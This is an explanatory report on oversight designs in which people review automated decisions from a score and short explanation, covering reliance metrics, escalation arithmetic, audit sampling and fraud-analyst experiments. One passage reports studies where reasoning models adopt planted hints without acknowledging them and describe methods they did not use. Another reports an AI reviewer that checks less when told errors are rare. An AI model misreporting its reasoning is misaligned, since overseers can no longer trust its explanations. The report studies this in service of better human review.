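# Reviewing automated decisions from a prediction and a short explanation: time saved and information lost

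## What it means to review a decision from its explanation alone

Banks, insurers, hospitals and online platforms use automated systems to sort payments, claims, patient files and posts, and in many of these places a person has to check the system's decisions. A careful check means opening the file, which is slow. In a shorter check, the reviewer sees only the system's output and a brief explanation of the reasons for it. Reviewers who work this way should get through more decisions in a day, but they cannot see anything the system overlooked.

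### One payment, five screens

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes a review screen for payments to an online retailer. A model gives each payment a risk score. If the score falls in a range where the model is uncertain, a fraud analyst accepts or declines the payment. The screen shows the analyst the score and details such as the shipping address, the billing email and the time since the last transaction. In part of the experiment, it also listed the six of the model's 111 factors that moved the score most, with red for those that raised the risk and green for those that lowered it.

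Suppose someone orders a $640 camera at 2 a.m., for delivery to an address that differs from the billing address. A screen like that one shows a score of 0.70 and a proposal to decline the payment. The record also shows that the same customer sent a parcel to the same address last December and nobody disputed the charge, but the six factors don't include that parcel.

| Arrangement | What the analyst sees |
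|---|---|
| Case only | The full record, December parcel included |
| Case and prediction | The full record, plus "0.70, decline" |
| Case, prediction and explanation | The full record, "0.70, decline" and the six factors |
| Explanation-only review | "0.70, decline" and the six factors |
| Case on request | "0.70, decline" and the six factors, with a button that opens the record |

An analyst who has the record may notice the parcel and let the payment through, but in explanation-only review even a careful analyst cannot notice it. With case on request, the analyst can notice it only if they press the button, and what they see on the screen gives them little reason to, because a 2 a.m. order to a different address sounds like fraud.

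The *case* is the material a decision is about. Here it is a transaction record, but elsewhere it could be a patient file, a document or a log. The *prediction* is the system's output on the case, such as a score, a label or a proposed decision, and it doesn't have to be about the future. The *explanation* is a short account of why the system gave that prediction.

An organisation that hides the full case from reviewers usually wants some way to have it reviewed. *Escalation* means sending a case from the quick review to a full one. An *audit sample* is a set of cases that the organisation picks at random and reviews with the full file, whatever the quick review concluded. Because an audit sample doesn't depend on somebody becoming suspicious, as escalation does, it can turn up a mistake like the camera one, where nothing on the short screen looks wrong.

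### Why organisations want the shorter view

Much of the pressure comes from volume. In security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, nearly all alerts are harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. At that rate, even if a screening tool kept every real attack and wrongly passed on only 1% of the harmless alerts, analysts would still get about 100 false alerts for each real one.

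Ndichu and colleagues say that analysts develop alert fatigue when the share of uninvestigated alerts, the false positive rate or the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift exceeds what the site can tolerate. Analysts cope by writing blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the tool's own severity score. Those who rely too heavily on the score are already reviewing from the prediction, though nobody designed or measured that arrangement. So analysts who aren't given a short view will sometimes improvise a worse one instead of reading every file in full.

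Designers of automated tools have often neglected the reviewer's time. *After the Breach* (2024), a study of how companies respond to attacks, calls reducing analysts' workload the real motivation for automated analysis, yet only one of the 11 systems it examined took the analyst's time into account. Condensing can also make information less useful to reviewers. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes an attempt to group tens of thousands of daily alerts. The groups hid important data because nobody could know in advance which grouping would be meaningful, so reviewers went back to inspecting the data by hand.

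Reviewing a decision from its explanation alone saves money because reviewers spend less time on each case, and it saves more when the reviewers are specialists. It can also protect privacy and spare reviewers distress, which would be reasons to do it even if reading the full record were free. A clerk who checks a claim from a list of factors does not read the claimant's whole medical history, and a moderator who reads "graphic violence, 0.97" does not watch the video. The privacy gain is only partial, because if a diagnosis is one of the factors, the clerk still learns it.

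### Over-reliance, and how to count it

A reviewer over-relies on a system by accepting a wrong prediction and under-relies on it by rejecting a correct one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses these definitions and distinguishes both behaviours from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Because over-reliance is behaviour, researchers can count it. The loan-decision experiment in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) measured it as the share of cases in which participants followed an incorrect recommendation.

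Counting over-reliance is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects everything never over-relies. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong predictions that the reviewer rejects or escalates, and the *false alarm rate* is the same share for correct predictions. *Discrimination* is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. Suppose the system is wrong on 10 payments out of 100. An analyst who rejects 6 of the 10 wrong predictions and 9 of the 90 correct ones has a catch rate of 60%, a false alarm rate of 10% and a discrimination of 50 points. An analyst who rejects 60% of predictions at random will, on average, have a catch rate and a false alarm rate of 60%, so their discrimination is zero. Accuracy is a poor measure of review because an analyst who accepts every prediction will be right 90% of the time without catching any errors.

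### The other "explanation-only"

Researchers also use "explanation-only" for nearly the opposite design, in which people see the case and the explanation but not the prediction.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked lay participants whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of the house. In the "AI-explanation-only" condition, participants also saw how strongly each feature counted for or against the model's answer, but not the answer itself. This strength was measured by the weight of evidence, log [P(feature | price class) / P(feature | other classes)], which is positive when the feature is more common in that price class than outside it. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people two meals and asked which had more of a given nutrient. Their "AI explanation only" design gave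 a relevant fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, but no recommendation. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked people to guess ages from photographs. In the explanation-only arms, participants saw the photograph and a map of the pixels that mattered to the model, but not the model's guess.

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) mention two sensible reasons for hiding a prediction in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of the experiments: leaving as much of the decision as possible to the person, and testing whether people can work out the prediction from the explanation. But participants in these experiments can examine the case itself, such as a house, a meal or a face, and must reach an answer themselves. In explanation-only review, the reviewer is given the answer without the case. Gajos and Mamykina found that their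 participants, who used a simulated AI that was always right, learned something about nutrition, and they suspect that the effort of reaching a decision was the cause. Their finding therefore doesn't support showing reviewers a decision such as "decline" at the start.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is a statement about the case or the system, whereas an *excerpt* is a passage copied from the case. Researchers often call both "explanations". Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) do so in *Teach Me to Explain*, but they separate "highlights", which are parts of the input, from free text, which need not use the input's words. In one of their examples, a system compares a sentence about a race dog running on a track with one about the dog running around his yard, and the correct label is "contradiction". A highlight would mark words such as "track" and "yard". The free-text explanation,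 "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", does not appear in the input.

When a reviewer doesn't have the file, an accurately copied excerpt is at least a true piece of it, while a free-text explanation can be false. But an excerpt can be selective. Wiegreffe and Marasović call a highlighted excerpt comprehensive when it includes all the evidence that supports the prediction. Such an excerpt can still omit evidence against the prediction, which is what a reviewer most needs.

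Explanations come in a few common kinds. Fraud analysts mostly see *factor weights*, and the two main methods for computing them are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slight changes to the case, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the real one for similar cases. The simple model's weights are the explanation. SHAP uses cooperative game theory to divide the prediction among the factors, as *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) describes. Each factor's weight is the average change in the prediction when that factor is added, taken over every possible order of adding the factors.

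For example, a model with two factors might give a score of 0.20 with neither factor, 0.50 with the unusual address alone, 0.30 with the late hour alone, and 0.70 with both. The address raises the score by 0.30 if it is added first and by 0.40 if it is added second, so its weight is the average, 0.35. The hour raises it by 0.10 or 0.20, so its weight is 0.15. The two weights add up to the total rise of 0.50.

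*Free text* is a sentence or two of ordinary prose written by a person or a model. A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a language model produces before its final answer. An interface may show the trace in full or in summary.

### Why an explanation may be unfaithful

A faithful explanation describes what actually drove the prediction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a faithful reasoning trace must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combine, but need not list every internal computation.

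Factor weights can be an inadequate explanation because LIME and SHAP calculate them after the model has made its prediction, and different methods give different lists. Jesus and colleagues compared the lists that SHAP and a third method, TreeInterpreter, produced for the same fraud model, and the two shared only 53% of their factors. LIME used just 34 of the 111 available factors across the whole experiment, and one of them appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. These results don't prove which list was wrong, but they do mean that the reasons an analyst reads depend partly on which software the organisation uses.

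The gap can be wider with reasoning traces, since the model generates the trace as text that may not match the computation behind the answer. Barez and colleagues collect evidence of such mismatches. In one set of tests from 2025, experimenters planted an answer in the question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another study, researchers examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, alongside more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits.

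It is unsettled how far this generalises. Barez and colleagues themselves note a warning that tests with planted hints can overstate unfaithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, but the comparison used only one kind of hint on one benchmark. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to perform the task. It also cites work in which models kept producing steps long after they had settled on an answer. If these findings hold, a trace from a hard, many-step problem deserves more trust than a paragraph attached to a quick yes-or-no classification. Much of the review work that organisations want to shorten is probably closer to the quick classification.

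People are not good at noticing bad explanations. Chu and colleagues gave some of their 1,058 participants randomly generated pixel maps that highlighted the background instead of the face. Participants rated these explanations 4.71 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.37 for the real ones, and the random maps did not significantly reduce how often they followed the model's guesses. The participants were crowdworkers with only a short guide to reading the maps, but they could see the photograph.

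The decision on the camera order is wrong even though its explanation is completely faithful. The late hour and the different address did drive the score.

### Three things a reviewer might learn

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three things people can learn from a system's output. In what follows, *f* maps cases to correct answers, and *g* maps cases to the system's predictions.

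- **Whether this decision is right.** The system errs on a case *X* when *f(X)* ≠ *g(X)*. For the camera, the question is whether declining is a mistake.
- **How the system behaves.** This is knowledge of *g*: for instance, that the model treats late-night orders as risky.
- **How the subject matter works.** This is knowledge of *f*: what fraud really looks like, whatever the model makes of it.

Most explanation methods use only *g*, the model's decision function. Chen and colleagues prove that once people can see the prediction, such an explanation cannot improve their understanding of *f*, the true relation between inputs and labels, or of where the model errs, unless they bring some knowledge of the task. They give the example of an alien who reads no human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball" in an article labelled "sports", the alien learns that the model connects that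 string with that label, but learns nothing about sports and cannot tell whether the label is correct. A person who knows the subject can judge whether a factor is relevant and whether it should count for or against the label. For example, someone who sees that a model called a hotel review fake because it contained the word "Chicago" has reason to doubt the prediction.

The proof assumes that the reviewer can see the case. When the case is hidden, the explanation becomes the reviewer's only source of facts about the payment. An experienced analyst can use those facts, and might well overturn a decision that rests on a silly factor, but can't weigh a fact that the explanation leaves out. What reviewers learn over weeks of such work is a question for experiments, and few existing experiments match this setting.

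Most of the studies left the case on the screen. Professional fraud analysts took part in the experiment by Jesus and colleagues and in a follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), but each study had only three analysts and showed the transaction data in every arm. Participants in other studies are mostly lay people. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and Lai and colleagues also found that experts are seldom the subjects, even when the task calls for expertise. Participants sometimes accept wrong predictions even with the case in view. Hiding it is unlikely to make them better at spotting errors, but only a study that hides the case can measure how much worse they would get.

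## How to weigh saved review time against lost information

An analyst who has the payment record open can always ignore it and decide from the score and the six factors alone. So a reviewer who had unlimited time and made perfect use of everything they read would never do worse for having the record. The only possible reason to hide it is that real reviewers have limited time and attention.

### What an ideal reviewer loses

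Suppose 100 payments produce the same short screen as the camera order, and 60 of them are fraudulent. A reviewer who sees only the screen can't tell the payments apart, so their best option is to decline all 100, and they are right 60 times. A reviewer who also opens the records finds that in 30 of the 100, the customer had already sent an undisputed parcel to the same address. Only 3 of those 30 are fraudulent, compared with 57 of the other 70. The reviewer accepts the 30, declines the 70, and is right 27 + 57 = 84 times. If earlier parcels were unrelated to fraud, the reviewer would still have declined all 100, and would have spent extra time without making better decisions.

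Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put this in the terms of decision theory. They give each action *a* a score *u(a, s)* that depends on the true state of affairs *s*. For any signal *V* that a reviewer might see, they define

R(V) = the average, over the values *v* that *V* can take, of max over *a* of E[*u(a, s)* | *V = v*].

R(V) is the average score of an ideal agent, one who knows how often each signal goes with each true state and always picks the best action. Call the case *X*, the prediction *Y* and the explanation *Z*. Guo and colleagues prove that R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y), so an ideal agent who has the case and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation. This is because software computes the explanation from the case and the prediction, and anyone who has both could in principle compute it too. The explanation is a "garbling" of them, meaning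 a version that can lose information but can't add any. A theorem that David Blackwell published in the early 1950s shows that an ideal agent never does better with a garbled signal than with the original, whatever the decision and however much each mistake matters.

The proof fails if the explanation draws on something outside the case, such as a separate fraud database, because even an ideal reviewer could then learn something new from the explanation. But that is a reason to show the explanation alongside the case, since the reviewer still loses no information by having both.

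Hiding part of the file can sometimes help a reviewer who is easily distracted, according to Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) in *Optimal Attention Management*. In their model, one party chooses what information to offer a decision-maker and cares only about the quality of the decisions. The decision-maker finds thinking an effort and chooses how much of the information to absorb. In their example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam in which each answer is true, false or uncertain. When attention takes moderate effort, the teacher gets better results by blurring some of the distinctions, so that the student concentrates on those that matter most for the score.

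In the model, full disclosure is always best when there are only two possible states, because there is only one distinction to learn. A reviewer who only has to judge whether a decision is right or wrong faces two states, so the model gives no reason to withhold the file for the reviewer's own good. The model also ignores any burden that the decision-maker's effort places on the party providing the information. An employer does pay for reviewers' time, and the better argument for the short view is that reviewers could use the time saved for other work.

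### How much of the value lies in the case

The same definitions give a way to measure what explanation-only review throws away. Let R(∅) be the score of an ideal agent who knows only the base rates and has to treat every case alike. Guo and colleagues split the total value of the information in a case into two parts:

R(X) − R(∅) = [R(Z) − R(∅)] + [R(X) − R(Z)].

The first bracket is what an ideal agent could gain from the explanation by itself. The second is what remains in the case.

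They applied this to an earlier experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighted words, or a pair of similar reviews, carried about 40–50% of the total value, so at least half was only in the full text. They also looked at chest X-rays, where the decision was whether to order an invasive test for a disease. Using the full case raised an ideal agent's score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the baseline. LIME, SHAP and examples of similar patients each added substantially less on their own, though the examples added more than the factor weights from LIME or SHAP.

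In a third task, the explanation was nearly enough on its own. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, and the task was to tell from a sample of output which model had produced it. The explanations described the patterns most active inside the model. With three such patterns, the rest of the material held only about 4% of the total value. This is probably because the question was about the system, which the explanation describes, rather than about a case, such as whether a hotel review is fake or a patient has heart disease.

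These figures are approximate, because Guo and colleagues had to group similar texts and images together to estimate them. They also describe an ideal agent, so they are a poor guide to how well people will do. In the hotel experiment, where participants could read the review, highlighted words raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Randomly highlighted words raised it by 7, so much of the gain can't have depended on which words the software picked. In a second experiment, on whether book reviews were positive, one type of explanation alone carried about half the total value, but participants' accuracy hardly changed because they could already tell a positive review from a negative one by reading it.

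Guo and colleagues accept that explanations can help people who aren't ideal decision-makers. A list of factor weights may take less effort to use than the raw case, and someone who knows the subject can check whether the weights make sense. Both benefits come from saving effort, which matters most when reviewers have little time or attention.

### Specialists and the clock

Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, argue that specialists gain little from AI help because they have to work through the problem to reach the right decision, and by then they no longer need the AI. In a pilot, they asked five people with backgrounds in administration and law to check a statement against a non-disclosure agreement. All five were right about a short contract, and four were right about a long one. The researchers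 concluded that they could expect AI predictions to help such people only under time pressure, and gave participants in the main experiments seven minutes per statement.

Even then, participants did worse than the model alone in every version of the experiment, by at least 9.6 points on a 100-point measure of accuracy. They had the contract on the screen and could reveal the model's prediction after a delay. When the model was wrong, they were right at most 28% of the time. Errors in the answer key may partly explain these results. When one of the researchers rechecked 29 answers on cases that the model had supposedly got wrong, 11 of the official labels needed changing. Still, AI help seems to be worth having only when time is short, and a shortage of time doesn't guarantee that it will work.

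Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues think it is more promising to have specialists read only the cases that the model probably got wrong. At an average of 212 seconds per statement, checking all 2,091 test statements would take 123 hours. Checking only the 237 that the model got wrong would take 14 hours, but that would require a way to pick out every mistake and nothing else. The best automatic selector they built found 30% of the mistakes. In explanation-only review with escalation, a person selects the cases, so the time saved depends on how well that person selects them.

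### A day with 2,400 reviewer-minutes

Each day, a hypothetical organisation's system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and its reviewers have 2,400 minutes between them. A full review takes 6 minutes and catches 80% of errors. If the reviewers only do full reviews of randomly chosen decisions, they can review 400, of which about 20 are wrong, and catch about 16 of those errors.

Reviewers could instead spend one minute on each of the 1,000 decisions, reading only the prediction and explanation, and escalate the suspicious ones for full review. The table compares random full review with two versions of this plan. In the first, reviewers escalate 60% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the right ones. In the second, they escalate 22% of each.

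| | Random full reviews | Quick review, 60% and 20% | Quick review, 22% and 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on quick review | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Full reviews | 400 | 220 | 220 |
| Wrong decisions among them | 20 | 30 | 11 |
| Right decisions among them | 380 | 190 | 209 |
| Total minutes | 2,400 | 2,320 | 2,320 |
| **Errors caught** | **16** | **24** | **8.8** |

Both quick reviews escalate 220 decisions and take the same number of minutes, so a manager who tracked only workload couldn't tell them apart. But the first catches 50% more errors than random review, while the second catches little more than half as many as random review. The difference comes from discrimination, which is 40 points in the first case and zero in the second.

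How much discrimination is enough? Write *q* for the minutes a quick review takes, *F* for the minutes a full review takes, *e* for the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* for the quick reviewer's catch rate and *f* for their false alarm rate. Screening one decision costs *q* minutes, plus *F* minutes if it goes up, which happens with probability *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. Comparing errors caught per minute under the two plans, quick review followed by escalation beats random full review when

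*c* − *f* > (*q* / *F*) / (1 − *e*).

The left side is discrimination. In the example, the right side is (1/6) / 0.95, so the quick review needs a discrimination of more than about 17.5 points. If the quick review took two minutes instead of one, it would need 35 points, and using the reviewer with 40 points would barely be worthwhile. The share of errors that a full review catches cancels out of the formula if it is the same for escalated and random cases. These figures are invented, so finding out whether real reviewers meet the threshold requires measuring their review times and discrimination.

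Automatic escalation rules can fail in the same way. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to the British prime minister into 21 topics, under eight different set-ups. The set-ups were about equally accurate, at 68–70% agreement with human coders. Yorke then applied the same rule to each set-up, sending a label to a human if its score was below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the labels, depending on the set-up. In the default set-up it flagged 36.0%, and accuracy among the remaining labels was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. Those figures imply a catch rate of about 65% and a false alarm rate of about 23%, close to the better reviewer in the table. When the model reasoned in writing before it answered, the rule flagged 0.9% of labels and caught fewer than 2% of the errors. The software may have been reading the score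 from a point in the text before the final answer.

If an organisation dislikes its results, telling reviewers to escalate more may not help. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people spot things under uncertainty, separates sensitivity, which is how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they want before acting. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious changes their criterion but gives them no more information, so the catch rate and the false alarm rate rise together. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI assistance usually miss changes in the criterion because they measure accuracy and agreement with the AI.

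The best criterion depends on the costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in simplified form is

β = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

A reviewer should escalate a decision when what they see is at least β times as likely to appear with a wrong decision as with a right one. β is the ratio of right to wrong decisions, multiplied by how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed error. With 950 right decisions and 50 wrong ones, the ratio of right to wrong is 19. If a missed error is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1, and the reviewer should escalate anything more typical of wrong decisions than of right ones. If the two are equally bad, β is 19, and a full review is justified only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely with a wrong decision.

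### When review makes right decisions wrong

So far the only drawback of a full review has been the six minutes it takes. But reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. Suppose a full review overturns 5% of the correct decisions it covers. Random full review then fixes 16 errors and creates 19 new ones. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the organisation would have done better with no review. The discriminating quick review fixes 24 errors and creates 9.5, while the undiscriminating one fixes 8.8 and creates about 10.

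A quick review with mediocre discrimination can be useful for choosing which decisions to read in full, but it does much more damage if it can overturn decisions without a full review. The better reviewer in the table would then fix 30 errors and overturn 190 right decisions, so wrong decisions would rise from 50 to 210 a day. A false alarm wastes a few minutes if it leads to a full review, but it might cancel a legitimate customer's order if it takes effect directly.

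The organisation could also hire more reviewers to read everything. A full review of all 1,000 decisions would take 6,000 minutes and catch 40 errors. The better quick-review plan saves 3,680 of those minutes but misses 16 more errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes dividing the minutes saved by the number of extra errors missed to get a "break-even defect cost", which here is 230 minutes per error. Leaving wrongly overturned decisions aside, the quick-review plan is the better choice if a missed error takes less than 230 minutes to fix. Otherwise, the organisation should hire more reviewers. The calculation works only if someone counts the missed errors. In Lijo's example of two analysts checking the same draft report, the one who takes 6 minutes and corrects nothing looks better on time alone than the one who takes 34 minutes and corrects two wrong figures.

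In Lijo's model, a reviewer who underestimates the system's error rate checks less, finishes sooner and lets more errors through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked drafts against company filings. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment involved no people, but the same problem would arise with case on request, where a reviewer who thinks errors are very rare has little reason to open the file.

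### Three kinds of error

A quick reviewer's catch rate depends on what sort of mistakes the system makes. Three versions of the camera order show the difference.

- **A wrong rule, stated in the explanation.** The explanation reads "declined because the shop doesn't deliver to an address other than the billing address". The shop does. Anyone who knows the shop's policy can spot this without the record.
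- **A fact misread.** The explanation gives the time of the order as 2 a.m., but the record has 2 p.m. Without the record, the reviewer can notice only if the false fact is implausible or clashes with something else on the screen. Nothing is odd about an order at 2 a.m. An accurate excerpt showing the time stamp would expose the mistake.
- **A fact left out.** This is the original camera order, with the December parcel missing from the screen. Nothing shown is false, so there is nothing for the reviewer to catch.

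Lawyers who check AI-drafted documents face the third problem even though they can read the whole draft. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, contrasts errors of commission, such as an invented citation, with errors of omission, such as a binding precedent missing from the draft. A lawyer can check a citation by looking it up, but has to redo the research the tool was supposed to do to find a missing precedent.

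*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of medical notes written by AI from recorded consultations, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Medical notes are summaries, so other systems may well omit less. But if even half of the 50 wrong decisions in the worked example came from omitted facts, the 60% catch rate would be very hard to reach. A reviewer who can't see what is missing would escalate those 25 decisions no more often than right ones, at 20%, and so catch 5. They would then have to catch all of the other 25 to reach 30. They could do a little better if something else on the screen, such as a borderline score, happened to be associated with omissions.

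Having the source isn't always enough to catch an omission. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges the transcript of a consultation and had them score a flawed note and an intact version of it. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when something was missing, where chance is 50%. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Still, the more sensitive of the two methods that worked this way flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and 6.2% of the intact ones. A fixed list of required facts might also help in explanation-only review, though only with facts that somebody thought to include. If every explanation had to state whether the customer had used the address before, it could not simply leave out the December parcel.

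The US food assistance program, SNAP (Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program), has official codes for similar errors. Auditors use them to record why a payment was wrong. The causes include a misapplied policy, a data-entry error, information that the applicant reported but the agency disregarded, and information that the applicant never reported. Even a full review of the file would miss this last kind of error, because an undisclosed job, for example, does not appear there.

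*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used these codes to simulate a review in which an AI reads each file and flags possible errors for a person to check. It assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and that an ordinary check of one part of a file takes 10 minutes. Checking only the flags brought 19 of 27 jurisdictions with error rates high enough to incur a federal penalty below the threshold. That number fell to 14 when the AI could detect only policy, data-entry and calculation errors, and rose to all 27 when it could also detect unreported facts. The types of error the AI could detect affected the results more than any other assumption Chohlas-Wood varied.

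In most jurisdictions, the cheapest way to reach the threshold was for reviewers to check the flags first and then search unflagged files in order of risk. Ordinary review guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much in the median jurisdiction. Part of this advantage comes from the simulation's assumption that a flag check had an 80% chance of correcting a real error, compared with 50% for an ordinary check. The flags also come with the information needed to check them, so the combined method is closer to review with excerpts than to explanation-only review.

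### What an audit sample can establish

If quick reviewers can't see omissions, you can't estimate the number of omissions from their escalations. You can estimate it by auditing a sample of decisions, but a small sample is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose 2% of a system's decisions are wrong, and auditors fully review 150 decisions chosen at random. Each decision has a 0.98 chance of being right, so the chance that all 150 are right is 0.98^150, or about 5%. Finding no errors in 150 reviews is therefore reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 2%, but not that it is close to zero. As a rule of thumb, if auditors review *n* decisions and find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one decision in 1,000 is wrong, they would need to review about 3,000 decisions and find no errors.

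This assumes that the auditors never miss an error. If they catch only 80% of errors, as the full reviewers do in the worked example, and the system is wrong 2% of the time, they will find errors in only 1.6% of cases. The chance that they find none in 150 reviews rises to about 9%, and they would need about 186 reviews without finding an error to have the same confidence.

Lijo uses this arithmetic to work out when an organisation can stop checking altogether. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error loses ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong. The organisation would need 352 full checks with no errors to establish that the rate is below that.

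The better quick-review plan in the worked example leaves 80 of the day's 2,400 minutes unused, enough for 13 audits. At that rate, 150 audits would take about 12 working days, but they would be too few to measure the quick reviewers' catch rate precisely. At an error rate of 5%, they would turn up only seven or eight wrong decisions, and if the quick review had escalated five of them, its true catch rate could easily be 40% or 85%. To estimate that rate to within about 14 percentage points either way, the organisation would need about 50 known errors. Finding them would take about 1,000 audits, which would use the spare minutes of about 15 five-day weeks.

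The depth of each audit matters as well as the number of audits. Every month, SNAP auditors draw a random sample of households, interview the participants again, and collect new information about their circumstances. This lets them find an undisclosed job that the first reviewer missed and that an auditor who only reread the file would also miss.

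## Timing experiments with fraud analysts, security analysts and content moderators

The worked example assumed six minutes for a full review and one minute for a quick one. In experiments with professional reviewers, full reviews were much shorter, taking moderators about 18 seconds per post and analysts about a minute per payment or email. But in nearly all of these experiments, the case stayed on the screen or one click away, so they can't show how much time hiding the case would save or how many more errors would get through.

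### Three fraud analysts and a risk score

In 2021, Jesus and colleagues published the first of two experiments with analysts at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Between them, three professional analysts judged 200 payments from the record alone, then 200 with the model's score added, and then 300 with each of the explanation methods LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. The researchers chose the payments so that about half were fraudulent.

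With the record alone, the analysts were right 62% of the time and took 59.5 seconds per payment. Adding the score cut the time to 44.6 seconds, but accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as chance. They caught 25% of the frauds instead of 36%, and declined 20% of the legitimate payments instead of 16%. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant only at a lenient threshold of 0.10 (p = 0.08).

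Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues recruited the same three analysts for the follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). They used 500 payments per arm and kept the fraud rate at 15%, the real rate among payments that go to an analyst. Besides accepting or declining a payment, analysts could now escalate it to a senior colleague, as they can in their normal work. This time the score saved them almost 30 seconds per payment, and accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.2%.

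| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Escalated, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Record and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| Record, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| Record, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 3.2% | 9.7% |
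| Record, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| Record, score and random factors | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| Record, score and irrelevant factors | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 1.6% | 9.7% |

Most of the 28 seconds saved per payment in 2022 came from fewer escalations to senior analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues added a penalty of 600 seconds for each escalation to represent the senior analyst's time. Analysts escalated 5.9% of payments with the record alone, which added about 35 seconds to the average, and 2.2% with the score, which added about 13. Without the penalty, the averages are roughly 44 and 38 seconds, so the score saved the analysts who made the first review about 6 seconds per payment.

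It is unclear why the score lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts used to seeing mostly legitimate payments may do badly on a batch that is half fraud. The share of fraud also affects overall accuracy directly, but not enough to explain the reversal. At the 2021 error rates, analysts reviewing a batch with 15% fraud would be right about 77% of the time with the record alone and 72% with the score. With explanations they would be right 78–81% of the time, so the 2021 finding that the record alone gives the best accuracy does depend on the artificial mix. The researchers changed several things at once, and some of the difference may be chance because the 2021 arms were small.

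In both experiments, the analysts saw the record first, the score second and the explanations last. Practice could therefore account for some of the time the score seemed to save.

### Why the second experiment counted money

Accuracy was a poor measure here too, because approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any arm of the 2022 experiment. Accuracy also gives a $10 order the same weight as a $1,000 order, and a missed fraud the same weight as a lost sale.

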